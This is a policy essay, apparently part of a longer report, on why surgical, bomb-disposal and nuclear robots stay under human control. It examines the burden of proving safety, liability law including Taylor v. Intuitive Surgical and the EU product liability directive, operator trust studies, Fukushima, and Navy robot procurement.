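A trainee surgeon can qualify to work alone by passing an examination and satisfying a supervisor, without first completing 30,000 operations without a mistake. Trainees watch, then do parts of operations under supervision, then whole ones, and a hospital can withdraw permission to operate from a surgeon whose patients do badly. It seems unfair to require statistical proof that a robot is safe when surgeons don't have to meet that standard.

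Autonomous robots are hard to prove safe partly because examiners learn less from each trial of software than from each trial of a person, since they already know a great deal about how people fail. A surgeon who has correctly identified the duct in fifty patients will almost certainly still recognise it when the lighting changes, but software may not. Participants in the 2023 sandbox listed lighting and temperature among the changes that could significantly affect an AI system's performance. A software fault also affects every robot that runs the software, while a surgeon's bad habit affects only that surgeon's patients.

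The objection still has some force, because the FDA assesses a surgical robot but leaves the surgeon's skill to medical boards and hospitals. When software takes over a decision, its manufacturer has to prove to the FDA that the software has a skill the FDA never tests in surgeons. Regulators can treat people and machines more equally where they measure both. For example, human weld inspectors detect about 90% of defects, and the AI in the second sandbox has to meet the same standard.

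A robot could also be approved for autonomous work in stages. One suggestion in the 2023 sandbox was that the AI first learn from the operator, then work under the operator's supervision, and then work by itself. ONR's 2026 report likewise suggests starting with strict controls and removing those that experience shows to be unnecessary. This would let a site collect evidence while the robot does useful work. But the supervisor has to notice a mistake in time to prevent harm, which Adelard compares to the job of a safety driver in a self-driving car. That is easier when a robot puts an item in the wrong waste bin than when a surgical robot makes a wrong cut.

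### A ban or a burden of proof

Most of these rules allow autonomy but require whoever wants it to prove that it is safe. The FDA has cleared three robots that remove tissue by themselves, and *Surgery 4.0* adds brain radiosurgery, which CyberKnife performs, as another example. Where a person approves the plan beforehand, the manufacturer has to prove that the machine follows the plan, but not that it can devise one during an operation. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) similarly recommends limiting the safety claims for nuclear robots to the autonomous parts and using proven technology for the rest.

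Software that keeps learning while it works comes closest to being banned. The 2023 sandbox concluded that sites were unlikely to be able to justify using it for any safety purpose, because its behaviour could change after they had approved it.

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that nuclear regulations often require an operator to be in complete control. One likely explanation is that sites create the requirement themselves. If a site's safety case relies on a person controlling every movement, the site has to keep a person in control until it writes a new safety case. Although Parliament never passed a rule against autonomy, people who work at the site would experience this requirement as one.

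It is less clear how much difference the burden of proof makes. Nuclear sites have few AI systems, but that may be because the burden deters operators or because they have had little reason to seek approval. In bomb disposal, the armed forces use the robots and decide whether they are safe enough, so they could accept weaker evidence if they badly wanted autonomy. They still have technicians steer the robots, which suggests that proof isn't the main obstacle there. The burden probably matters most in soft-tissue surgery, where software has come closest to doing the work and a manufacturer would need about a thousand patients to show that it is safe.

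## Who pays when a robot causes harm

A robot that has passed every approval can still injure someone. Liability for such injuries is a common explanation for remote control. When a surgeon commands every movement, the surgeon is the obvious person to blame for a bad one. If software chose the movement, the patient would blame the company that made the software, so the company has a good reason to leave the surgeon in charge.

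The law treats the three fields very differently, so we can test this explanation. A patient, a soldier and a neighbour of a nuclear site would each have to claim from someone different if a robot's tool went a few millimetres too far and injured them. The patient's claim would be a much greater risk to the robot's maker than the other two.

### An injured patient

A patient who sues a surgeon for malpractice usually has to show that the surgeon was less careful or skilful than a competent surgeon would have been, and that this caused the injury. The hospital may also have to pay, because it employs the surgeon or because it was careless in letting the surgeon operate. To win against the robot's maker, the patient normally has to show that the robot was defective, for example because of a faulty part, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings.

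The Washington Supreme Court's *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017) involved all of these defendants. In September 2008 a urologist, Scott Bildsten, used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. The wall of Taylor's rectum tore during the operation. He later suffered respiratory failure and an infection, could no longer walk without help, and died about four years after the operation.

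Bildsten had removed 80 to 100 prostates through open incisions, but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Intuitive advised surgeons to begin with simple cases and avoid patients with a body mass index of 30 or more or earlier surgery on the lower abdomen. It also advised them to tilt the patient steeply head-down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had undergone three operations on his lower abdomen. Bildsten did not tilt him steeply because of his weight.

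Taylor sued Bildsten, Bildsten's partner, their practice and the hospital, and added Intuitive later. Every defendant except Intuitive settled before the trial. The judge dismissed the claim that the robot was defective and every other claim against Intuitive except one about its warnings. At trial, Intuitive's expert witness told the jury that Bildsten had been negligent. The jury found in Intuitive's favour.

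The Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge should have told the jury that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. The hospital let surgeons use the robot alone after two supervised operations, but experts testified that surgeons don't become confident with it until they have done 150 to 250. The court also applied strict liability to the warnings, so Taylor's widow had to show that they were inadequate but not that Intuitive had been careless. *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn* (Miller, 2017) called the decision a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the law. Justice Madsen, who dissented, agreed that Intuitive owed the hospital a warning but thought a patient couldn't sue over the failure to give one.

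Even so, the ruling left Intuitive with a strong defence, because the jury could consider whether Bildsten's negligence was a "superseding cause", a later act that relieves the maker of responsibility. The maker may therefore owe nothing if a surgeon ignores specific warnings, even if it should have warned the hospital too.

### If the robot had chosen the cut

Suppose software had chosen where to cut while Bildsten watched. He might still be at fault for accepting an unsuitable patient or failing to stop the robot in time, but he would not have made the cut himself. The main issue would become the robot's design, which the jury in the real case never had to consider.

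A maker could then pay more even if its robot injured fewer people. Suppose surgeons using a remote-controlled robot injure 30 patients in 10,000 operations, and the maker has to compensate 3 of them while surgeons and hospitals compensate the other 27. If an autonomous robot injured only 10 patients in the same number of operations but its maker had to compensate them all, the maker would pay more than three times as much.

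Liability need not stop the maker. In this invented example, surgeons, hospitals and their insurers would save the cost of 27 injuries, so hospitals could pay more for the robot, and the maker could use the extra money to insure itself. Liability matters mostly because safety is so hard to prove. When nobody knows the robot's true injury rate, an insurer will charge extra for the uncertainty, which makes such a deal harder to reach.

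American law could also favour autonomy, because the maker of an autonomous surgical robot might face fewer lawsuits if the robot had to go through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest procedure. Since a US Supreme Court decision in 2008, makers of devices approved this way have had broad protection from design claims under state law. Makers of devices cleared through the easier 510(k) procedure, as the da Vinci was, mostly lack this protection.

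The European Union is moving the other way. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026, as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) clarified. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product and treats its developer as a manufacturer. The patient has to prove that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

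Proving that a neural network was defective could be almost impossible for a patient. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect was likely. The court must then presume the defect unless the maker can rebut the presumption. The maker also remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from software or updates under its control. If it designs a robot that can develop unexpected behaviour, it is liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

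Under the directive, a surgeon's mistake also helps the maker less than it did in *Taylor*. If a defect and the surgeon's mistake together cause an injury, the mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient, although national law may let the maker recover some of that money from the surgeon or hospital. The maker doesn't have to pay if the robot wasn't defective and only the surgeon was at fault. In most countries, it can also avoid paying by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

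Robots already on the market stay under the old rules. But a robot substantially modified by a software update counts as a new product, and an update that let a robot cut by itself might well be a substantial modification. For remote surgery, the directive even gives makers a reason to add a little autonomy. A robot that becomes unsafe when its internet connection fails could be defective, so it needs a way to stop safely without the surgeon.

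### An injured bomb technician

An American soldier generally can't sue the government for an injury suffered in the course of military service. This rule comes from a 1950 case, *Feres v. United States*. The soldier receives military medical care and disability benefits instead, and may be able to sue the company that made the equipment.

The company has a defence that Intuitive lacked. In 1983 David Boyle, the co-pilot of a Marine helicopter, survived a crash off Virginia but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was badly designed, since it opened outwards against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded $725,000, but an appeal court overturned the award. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a supplier of military equipment isn't liable for a design defect if three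 conditions hold:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

If the Navy approved a detailed design for a robot's arm, a technician injured because of that design would probably get nothing from the maker. The defence wouldn't cover a badly made part, because the part wouldn't meet the specifications. It might not cover a standard catalogue robot either. The Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number, and said the government would have no significant interest in which way their hatches opened.

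The U.S. Supreme Court set clearer limits on this protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016, a Taliban operative who worked for a contractor at an American base in Afghanistan blew himself up and seriously injured Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him. The Army blamed the contractor, Fluor, for poor supervision. The majority held that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do the very thing the lawsuit challenges. Hencely's suit could go ahead because Fluor had allegedly violated the military's instructions. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) points out that Congress could still pass a law giving contractors broader protection.

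This could matter for autonomous robots, because makers would find it harder to argue that an official approved a particular movement by a neural network than a drawing of a hatch. Even a network's developers can't fully specify what it will do. If judges decided that no official had approved the movement, makers would be legally safer with a technician at the controls. That is a guess about future cases, and it can't explain why technicians were already steering robots in the 1970s.

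Police bomb squads do much the same work under different rules. The law firm Reed Smith (2008) describes rulings that applied the *Boyle* defence to nonmilitary products, but the federal government had bought those products. A maker that sells a standard robot to a city can't normally rely on the defence. An injured officer would usually receive workers' compensation from the city and could also sue the maker. A bystander might sue both the city and the maker, depending on how far state law protects the city.

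Robot makers are more exposed to liability when they sell to the police than when they build to a military specification, yet police technicians also steer their robots. This comparison is fairer than one between an army and a hospital because police and military bomb disposal are so similar. British soldiers have been able to sue the Ministry of Defence since 1987, with an exception for combat, yet British technicians still fire the disruptors that disable bombs.

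### A leak at a nuclear site

If a robot arm at a British nuclear site punctures a container and radioactive material contaminates a neighbour's farm, the company that runs the site has to pay, whether or not it was at fault. The robot's maker does not have to pay, even if the robot was defective. Lawyers call this channelling because it directs every claim to one company, which must have insurance or other money set aside.

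The rule comes from the Paris Convention, a 1960 treaty that covers much of western Europe, and Britain applies it through the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. The site's operator can recover the money from the maker only if their contract expressly allows it. Japan has had a similar law since 1961, with no limit on what the operator may have to pay. Under the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a court may find a supplier liable, but the financial protection arranged for the site covers the supplier too, so the effect is much the same. The EU's new directive leaves nuclear accidents to the international conventions where these apply.

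Channelling liability for a nuclear accident to one company removes the supposed advantage of having a person to blame. A neighbour of the site receives the same compensation from that company whether a person or a program moved the robot's arm.

Makers are well protected from claims over a radioactive release, but most robot accidents at a nuclear site wouldn't cause one, and makers have much less protection in those. If the arm crushed a maintenance worker's hand, the worker could claim from the employer, and perhaps from the maker, as in any factory. If it wrecked a glovebox without hurting anyone, the site's operator would have to bear the loss or rely on its contract with the maker, because the Paris Convention doesn't cover damage to the installation itself and the EU directive doesn't cover property used only for professional purposes.

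### What the comparison can prove

People steer the robots in every setting in the table, although the maker's risk varies widely.

| Setting | Who normally compensates the injured person | Maker's risk from a design defect |
|---|---|---|
| American surgery | Surgeon and hospital, or the maker if the robot or its warnings were defective | High |
| US military bomb disposal | The government, through benefits | Low if the government approved the design |
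| US police bomb disposal | The city, or the maker if the robot was defective | Fairly high |
| Nuclear site, radioactive release | The site's operator | Very low |
| Nuclear site, ordinary accident | The employer, or the maker if the robot was defective | Much as in a factory |

Some surgical robots remove bone, prostate tissue and hair follicles by themselves, even though surgery is where makers are most exposed to lawsuits. If fear of lawsuits were the main cause of remote control, autonomy should have advanced furthest where makers had the most protection. Maker liability is therefore not needed to explain remote control, and it doesn't always prevent autonomy.

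Liability could still make a difference in soft-tissue surgery. Handling a home-made bomb or melted nuclear fuel may be too hard for software under any liability law, in which case protecting manufacturers would change nothing. To test whether liability matters for surgery, we would need to compare equally capable robots under different liability rules. The EU directive may eventually make that possible, although Europe and the United States also approve devices differently, which would complicate the comparison.

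A defender of the liability explanation could reply that the people who use robots fear blame as well as the makers. Under liability channelling, the operator of a nuclear site pays for a release whoever built the robot, so the risk falls on the company that decides how to use the machine. That company gains nothing by having a technician to blame, but it may still avoid software whose failure rate it can't estimate. Army officers don't face product liability suits, but an accident can still end their careers. If a bomb goes off while a technician is steering the robot, the officer can show an inquiry that everyone followed the usual procedure, whereas an officer who had approved an autonomous robot would have to defend that choice.

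The reply is plausible, but it makes the explanation much harder to test by comparing the three fields, because careers and reputations are at stake in all of them, while the threat of lawsuits against makers varies. It also calls for a different remedy, since a law that protected makers from lawsuits would not protect the officer's career or reputation.

### Blaming the nearest person

Operators have their own reason to worry about blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that after an accident with an automated system, people tend to blame the nearest human, even one who had little control. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame and so protects the machine's reputation. Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, which may influence the courts but aren't the same as legal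 liability.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off and left the flying to two fairly young pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The nose then rose so high that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again.

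The pilots also couldn't feel each other's movements through the controls, and at one point one pilot was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. The official French report listed several causes, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

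In May 2026, however, a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and found them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. Airways, an aviation magazine, reports that the court criticised the companies for not dealing sooner with the icing and inadequate pilot training. They were convicted even though the pilots took much of the blame at first. The judgment isn't final, because Airbus (2026) is appealing. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000. Together the fines come to about €2,000 for each person who died, so the companies probably care far more about the damage to their reputations.

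*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) also tested how people divide blame between a person and a machine. Participants read short stories about cars under shared control. In one, the brakes fail, and the driver could swerve around a man in the road but doesn't. The car's software could override the driver but doesn't either. When only one of the two made a mistake, participants blamed whichever it was. When both did, participants blamed the machine less. This supports Elish's idea for accidents in which both fail, but it also shows that people will blame a machine when the mistake is clearly the machine's. People who hear weeks of evidence in court may judge differently from people who read a short story.

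Blaming Bildsten was reasonable, whatever the hospital and Intuitive should also have done, because he moved the instruments himself and had clear warnings. He was not in a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for a failure they had little control over. The same is true of most people who steer a robot continuously. The risk is greater under supervised autonomy, because supervisors may still be blamed for movements they no longer control.

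In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that the safety driver, whose job was to watch and take over, was nevertheless charged with negligent homicide. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) warns that clinicians and remote operators could be in a similar position, because the person nearest the accident is often the easiest to sue.

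A surgeon who watches a robot place stitches could therefore be formally responsible for the outcome without having the time or information to change it. Someone in that position might reasonably prefer to control the robot directly. Unlike the maker's fear of lawsuits, this motive could apply in all three fields, and it would be strongest with the partly autonomous robots that did well in experiments. So far, the evidence for it comes from aircraft and cars, not from surgeons or technicians who turned down an autonomous robot.

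## What operators trust a robot to do

Operators who turn down help from software may be worried about blame, or they may expect the software to fail. If the software works, improving it won't change much, and the remedy is training or persuasion. If it is unreliable, operators are doing their job by refusing it, and their distrust results from the difficulties with handling and proof.

In *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency*, Louca, Vrublevskis and colleagues (2023) define trust as a willingness to rely on a system because one is confident that it will behave as expected, and trustworthiness as the assurance that it will. By these definitions, saying that operators don't rely on a robot because they don't trust it is nearly circular. Distrust is a separate cause of operators' reluctance to rely on a robot only if it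 differs between robots that are equally reliable and equally well understood, or persists after a robot has improved.

### Two ways to get it wrong

An operator can refuse a robot that would have done the job well, or rely on one that fails. Which mistake is worse depends on the job. Suppose the software fails with probability f, the operator fails with probability h, a failure costs C, and handing over the job saves S. Handing over is worthwhile if

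(f − h) × C < S.

Suppose the software fails 5% of the time, the operator fails 1% of the time, and handing over saves one minute. When driving across a car park, if a failure delays the job by ten minutes, the software's extra failures add an average of 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 minutes. That is less than the minute saved, so the operator should let the robot drive. When cutting a wire, if a failure delays the job by a working day of 480 minutes, the extra failures add about 19 minutes, so the operator should cut the wire. An operator with the same opinion of the software in both cases should still hand over only the driving, so refusing to let software touch a bomb is weak evidence of distrust.

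The operator has to guess f, and experiments suggest that people adjust their guesses faster when a robot becomes unreliable than when it recovers. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study of people who could choose how much a robot navigated by itself. After the robot became reliable again, they took longer to return to autonomous driving than they had taken to abandon it.

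Refusing to trust a robot can also do damage. One operator lost confidence in a team of cave-searching robots, took control and rolled them over. The operator would have done better to leave them alone.

In the rabbit operations in Seoul, the surgeon could easily have trusted the software too much. It was poor at recognising the stage of the operation, so the surgeon was right to keep signalling the stages by hand. People can also trust a machine too much because of how it is presented. *Technology Trust* (Anderson and Mun, 2021) cites cases in which people trusted a machine more than it deserved because they thought of it as human.

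### Thirteen expert operators

Louca and colleagues asked people who operate remote arms for a living what makes them trust their equipment. They interviewed four nuclear operators, three surgeons, three operators of underwater vehicles and three bomb disposal operators, for 47 minutes on average. They wanted to learn how to build remote-controlled arms for space, where delay is unavoidable.

The researchers sorted the answers into requirements and scored how strongly each person felt about each one. "Must have" earned 3 points, "should have" 2, "could have" 1 and "will not have" −3. They divided each requirement's total by the number of people, and a score above 2 made the requirement mandatory. For example, eleven of the thirteen people rated understanding the system's capabilities and limitations a "must have", which gives 11 × 3 / 13 = 2.54. This was the highest score across all four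 fields combined.

| Group | Delay tolerated when steering an arm directly | Score for understanding the system | Highest-scoring requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (4) | None noticeable | 2.25 | Five tied at 2.25, including understanding |
| Surgery (3) | None noticeable | 3.00 | Understanding, tied with accredited safety checks |
| Underwater (3) | None to 2 seconds | 2.00 | Clear communication with the support team, 3.00 |
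| Bomb disposal (3) | None to 1 or 2 seconds | 3.00 | Understanding |

Louca and colleagues conclude that an engineering understanding of the system was the top priority in every field except surgery, but their scores only partly support this. Understanding ranked first outright only among the bomb disposal operators, and the underwater operators cared more about talking to their support team. The surgeons all considered understanding essential, but they meant knowing what the robot can do rather than how it works inside. The groups were so small that one person not mentioning a requirement could lower its score by a whole point.

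Surgeons differed from the other operators, most of whom were trained engineers who had to diagnose and repair their own machines. One surgeon explained that trust begins with the reputation of the manufacturer, whose experts come to the hospital to demonstrate a new robot and deal with problems. After that, surgeons "largely accept it's going to do what it's meant to do".

If other surgeons agree with these three, distrust is unlikely to be what keeps surgical robots under direct control. A robot with official approval and a respected manufacturer would already have much of what the three asked for. But they would want more from the software than they get from a drill. They asked for a way to compare the robot's estimated position with its actual position, and for a system that can report the reasons for its decisions. It would be hard to get those reasons from a neural network that turns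 images into movements.

### Where nuclear operators take over

The interviewers also asked everyone when they would rather the machine took the lead. The paper reports only the nuclear operators' answers. They were comfortable letting the arm make large movements through free space, or do anything repeatable, by itself, but not letting it handle contact. One was happy for the equipment to be in control, "but not when it comes to actually doing the task".

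That operator gave the example of screwing in a nut. The nut may start at an angle and damage the thread, so the operator wants to feel that it is going in properly. As with unscrewing a stuck cap, touch supplies information that a camera can't.

These operators already use some automation. An operator writes each pre-programmed movement, and a second person reviews it before it is cleared for use. The operators trust these movements because they know who checked them. They are more careful when they steer the arm through a virtual model, which can lag by up to a fifth of a second. They use the model only for large movements in free space and keep a hand ready for the emergency stop.

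It is harder to say whether operators are right to insist on controlling the robot themselves when it touches something. Some of them work in reactors where they know the whole layout and everything is fixed down when not in use, which removes much of the uncertainty that defeats software elsewhere. Software with a force sensor might well detect a crossed thread there. But an operator who has never seen it do so has no good reason to assume that it can, and the harm from a damaged thread inside a reactor could far outweigh the time saved.

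Operators rely on their robots for more when they have no alternative. The underwater operators usually steer through a fibre-optic cable, but over a sound link, with delays of up to a minute, they make safety checks and send only high-level commands. One team had to work with a two-second delay because of a fault, but could still replace components and join connectors once they got used to it. Some of the nuclear operators and surgeons, who normally have no noticeable delay, said they would refuse to use a system that had one. Their mistakes would be more serious, but they have also never had to learn to work with a delay.

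### What bomb technicians want from new equipment

The bomb disposal operators trusted procedures more than gadgets. They often have to open a car door with the robot's gripper, which can slip as the door swings. The operator then has less than a second to react, so a one-second delay makes it impossible to respond in time. One team solved the problem by attaching a crowbar to the robot with tape and cable ties and using it to hook the door open. One of the bomb disposal operators ruled out a robot that changes its own tools, although one of the nuclear operators wanted that feature.

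Anderson and Mun also found a preference for simple machines. Their research, part of a US Marine Corps effort to assess commercial equipment for bomb disposal, began with informal interviews with people they describe as bomb disposal technicians. The technicians considered hands-on experience critical, and gave as much weight to a machine's reputation within the team as to their own experience with it. They liked machines with only the features the mission needed, and they rejected new technology in favour of older systems they trusted more.

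This is the best evidence that technicians might refuse autonomy that works, but it doesn't prove that they have. The group was small, and some members had been seriously injured when technology failed, which Anderson and Mun acknowledge may have biased the results. The injuries may have made them too suspicious of new equipment, or their suspicion may be justified. Preferring an older robot is also sensible when a technician has years of evidence about it and has seen the new one only in an afternoon's demonstration.

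Anderson and Mun want to give technicians some of that evidence in advance. Their proposed score gives a machine up to 100 points each for its hardware, algorithms and links (sensors and connections), for a maximum of 300, like the Marines' fitness test. Experiments would then compare how willing people are to accept autonomous, remote-controlled and cable-controlled machines with and without the score. The paper reports no results yet. The score could help if it reflected real performance, but if it was merely familiar, it could lead technicians to trust an unreliable machine.

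Other military writers treat distrust as an established problem. *This Is My Robot* (Yurkovich, 2020), a Marine major's thesis, starts from the premise that autonomous systems often go unused because people doubt their performance and reasoning. Marine Corps Times' *Robots are coming to Marine units* (2021) quotes its claim that "a large determinant of use is trust". Neither statement distinguishes justified doubts from unjustified ones.

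Bomb technicians don't dislike robots in general, and news stories have described some becoming attached to theirs. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb disposal personnel about the robots they used every day. Some of them attributed human traits to their robots, but they didn't expect the same things from a robot as from a human teammate.

Carpenter explains that members of a bomb disposal team often advise their leader during a mission, because each is assumed to be an expert whose view is worth hearing. A robot that chose its own actions would take on part of a colleague's role, whereas the robots in Carpenter's interviews were tools that a person steered. The study therefore suggests that being fond of a robot is different from trusting its judgement, but it can't show how technicians would treat a robot with good judgement.

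### An exercise in Germany

German nuclear companies and research centres founded the Kerntechnische Hilfsdienst (KHG) in 1977 to deal with accidents. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* describes a five-day exercise in which KHG trained visiting researchers to operate its robots. After a warm-up, the trainees had to drive a robot called Telemax to a mock contaminated room. They hooked the door handle with a wire loop, reversed the robot to pull the door open, and drove over a steep ramp. Inside, they had to find an object the size of an AA battery and put it in a shielded container.

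Three trainees took about 65 minutes on average to do this, and two of them needed a colleague near the robot to guide them. They tired, made unnecessary movements and found it hard to avoid mistakes. They would presumably have welcomed help with steering the arm, but none of KHG's robots has any autonomous functions.

The operators in this exercise therefore had no autonomous functions to refuse. KHG wants robots that are simple and can run around the clock, and the researchers found emergency responders very cautious about technology that hasn't been systematically tested. The professional operators weren't against autonomy, but they said they wanted it introduced carefully and gradually, with a person still involved. The researchers favour the same approach and heard these views in informal conversations, so the operators may have agreed partly out of politeness. Still, it is reasonable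 to ask for systematic tests first, and a manufacturer could meet that condition.

### What happened at Fukushima

The clearest supposed case of operators refusing working autonomy is the response to the 2011 Fukushima accident. Chiou and colleagues say the responders chose to steer entirely by hand because of a lack of trust. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* repeats the point, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Manolis Chiou and Rustam Stolkin co-wrote both papers.

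Both papers cite *Emergency response to the nuclear accident* (Nagatani, Kiribayashi and colleagues, 2013), an account by engineers who prepared rescue robots for the plant. Its abstract is about preparing robots for surveillance missions inside the damaged buildings, not about operators' attitudes to autonomy, so it is weak support for such a definite claim about why people acted as they did.

In other accounts, people involved with the robots emphasise more basic problems. Engineers had two months to adapt Quince, a small tracked robot, for the plant. According to TEPCO (2016), they replaced its radio link with a cable, added cameras and sensors, and made it more reliable, easier to operate and better at climbing stairs. Quince arrived in June 2011. On its sixth mission, in October, it reached the top floor of the reactor 2 building, but its cable was damaged on the way back and the robot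 had to be left behind.

TEPCO responded by adding automatic cable winding and a backup radio link to a later version, both of which help keep the operator connected. A robot that could find its own way out after losing contact might also have solved the problem, but it would have had to cross rubble and stairs while dragging a damaged cable.

The roboticist Hajime Asama (2024) similarly names communication failures, operating mistakes and radiation damage as direct causes of trouble, and recommends better networks, training, clearer displays and hardier electronics. *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident*, a 2012 review, found that the major lessons concerned organisation and how to run the operations. Distrust of autonomy does not appear among these causes or major lessons.

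One of the lead operators, known only as S.H., kept a blog about the work. The Kurzweil Library's *Fukushima robot operator writes tell-all blog* (2011) summarises his complaints, including having to work the controls in five pairs of gloves and see the screen from behind a bulky mask. He wanted controls that were easier to use. An operator in those conditions had good reason to want help from software but little chance to find out whether it was dependable.

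Distrust may well have been part of the reason operators at Fukushima steered the robots by hand. Nobody had tested the autonomous functions in the reactor buildings after the explosions, and a lost robot could block a route that the next one needed. Because the software was unproven there, Fukushima is a poor example of people rejecting a reliable system.

### Trust after practice

If distrust comes mainly from a lack of evidence, it should fall once people have watched a robot work. In a trust experiment, Chiou and colleagues had 20 university students and staff drive a simulated robot through a disaster scene to find a victim and return. Everyone made the same trip five times and could switch between steering the robot and letting it drive itself. For ten of them, the software could also switch modes.

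To make each trip harder for both the robot and the operator, the researchers disturbed the robot's laser sensor for 30 seconds and had the operator compare pairs of rotated shapes for another 30 seconds. After each trip, the operator rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 5.

When both the person and the software could switch, average trust in the robot rose from 4.6 after the first trip to 4.9 after the last. Participants' confidence in themselves rose more, from 3.75 to 4.5. When only the person could switch, trust in the robot rose from 4.35 to 4.55, which could be due to chance. Trust started high, perhaps because everyone had already had 20 to 25 minutes of training, so it had little room to rise.

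In both groups, participants let the robot drive for nearly 80% of the time, and the researchers found no correlation between trust in the robot and use of autonomy. Among participants who alone decided when to switch between manual and autonomous driving, those with a stronger belief that they control what happens in their lives trusted the robot less but didn't use autonomous driving noticeably less. The experiment gave no sign that slightly lower trust makes people steer by hand more often, but with only ten people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

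Mistakes in the simulator could only waste the volunteers' time, and the task they handed over was driving, which experts also hand over readily. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether a technician would come to trust a robot with a bomb after five successful attempts, or whether five would be enough to justify that trust.

Other experiments by the same research group suggest that software can easily lose the trust it has gained. They tested a program that switched a robot between manual and autonomous driving, both in a simulated course and in a real building. Chiou and colleagues think operators trusted the program in the simulation because it didn't interfere unnecessarily there, as it did in the real building. Operators were more willing to share control with the program when its decisions suited the task.

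### When distrust can outlast its reasons

Most of this evidence fits the view that people trust a robot more when it is reliable and they understand it. Nuclear operators accept movements that a colleague has checked, surgeons accept a robot that experts vouch for, and volunteers let a robot drive after half an hour of practice. All of them would probably accept more automation if they saw it work. A meta-analysis that Chiou and colleagues review found that a robot's performance, including its reliability and failure rate, influences trust more than anything else.

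Chiou and colleagues report that operators switch between manual and autonomous driving not only because of performance but also out of habit or a preference for being in control. Such tendencies probably cause some unnecessary manual driving, but they would have to be far stronger than in these experiments to keep bomb disposal, nuclear cleanup and surgical robots under remote control.

Distrust is most likely to become a barrier of its own where people won't use a machine until they have experience with it, but can get that experience only by using it. Bomb technicians come closest to this. They trust what they and their teammates have used, so they may not trust a new robot even if it is better than the old one. Louca and colleagues found a solution that operators in all four fields supported, which is to test a system in software, then on a physical mock-up, and only then on the real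 job. Technicians could let a robot drive and open doors on a training ground for months before it went near a bomb.

KHG's operators can't learn to trust autonomous functions that their robots don't have, however open they are to using them. Someone first has to buy robots with those functions.

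## How procurement, professions and costs keep operators in place

A robot gets autonomous functions only if somebody orders and pays for them. Purchasing offices usually make that choice, rather than the bomb technicians and nuclear operators who use the robots, and they often make it years earlier. They also have to consider weight, spare parts and price.

### From a written requirement to a robot

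Armed forces usually buy equipment by writing down what it has to do and paying a company to meet that requirement. If the requirement leaves out a function, the company has little reason to add it.

The US Navy set up the Advanced Explosive Ordnance Disposal Robotic System (AEODRS) to develop three robots that all the American services could share. The smallest would fit in a backpack and the largest would weigh 750 pounds. Johns Hopkins APL's *The AEODRS Program* (2013), a briefing from the laboratory that designed the common architecture, traces the project to 2008 and says the robots of the time worked well. The Navy mainly wanted to escape "vendor lock", in which the services had to return to the same company for every upgrade because each manufacturer used its own plugs, mounts and software. These differences also made it hard to fit a new device to an existing robot, according to *Advanced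 Explosive Ordnance Disposal Robotic System (AEODRS)* (Hinton, Zeher and colleagues, 2011). The Navy therefore wanted companies to build the new robots from interchangeable modules, including one for autonomous behaviour.

In a later briefing with the same title, Ryan (2017), an assistant manager of the programme, listed the autonomous functions that the Navy required in the robots and those it only wanted.

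| Function | Required | Desired |
|---|---|---|
| Driving by itself | Where GPS works | Without GPS |
| Obstacles | Detect them | Avoid them |
| Mapping | In two dimensions | In three dimensions |
| Using the arm | Follow the operator's commands for the gripper; change tools by itself | Grasp objects by itself |

Mobility Engineering's *A Modular Approach to Video Designation of Manipulation Targets for Mobile Manipulators* describes an aid that two Navy engineers designed for the larger robots. The operator clicks on an object in the camera picture, such as a grenade inside a backpack. A laser scanner measures where the object is, and software moves the arm to it. The requirement was for the arm to move to the object "but not grasp it", so a company could meet the requirement with a robot that never grasped anything by itself.

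The requirement therefore left contact to the operator, which the nuclear operators interviewed by Louca and colleagues also preferred. Whoever wrote it probably thought autonomous grasping was too difficult or too risky. If so, the requirement prolonged an existing reason for human control rather than adding a separate one. The Navy planned to introduce the largest robot in fiscal 2023 and would presumably have used it for years, with a division of labour between operator and robot that was settled by 2017.

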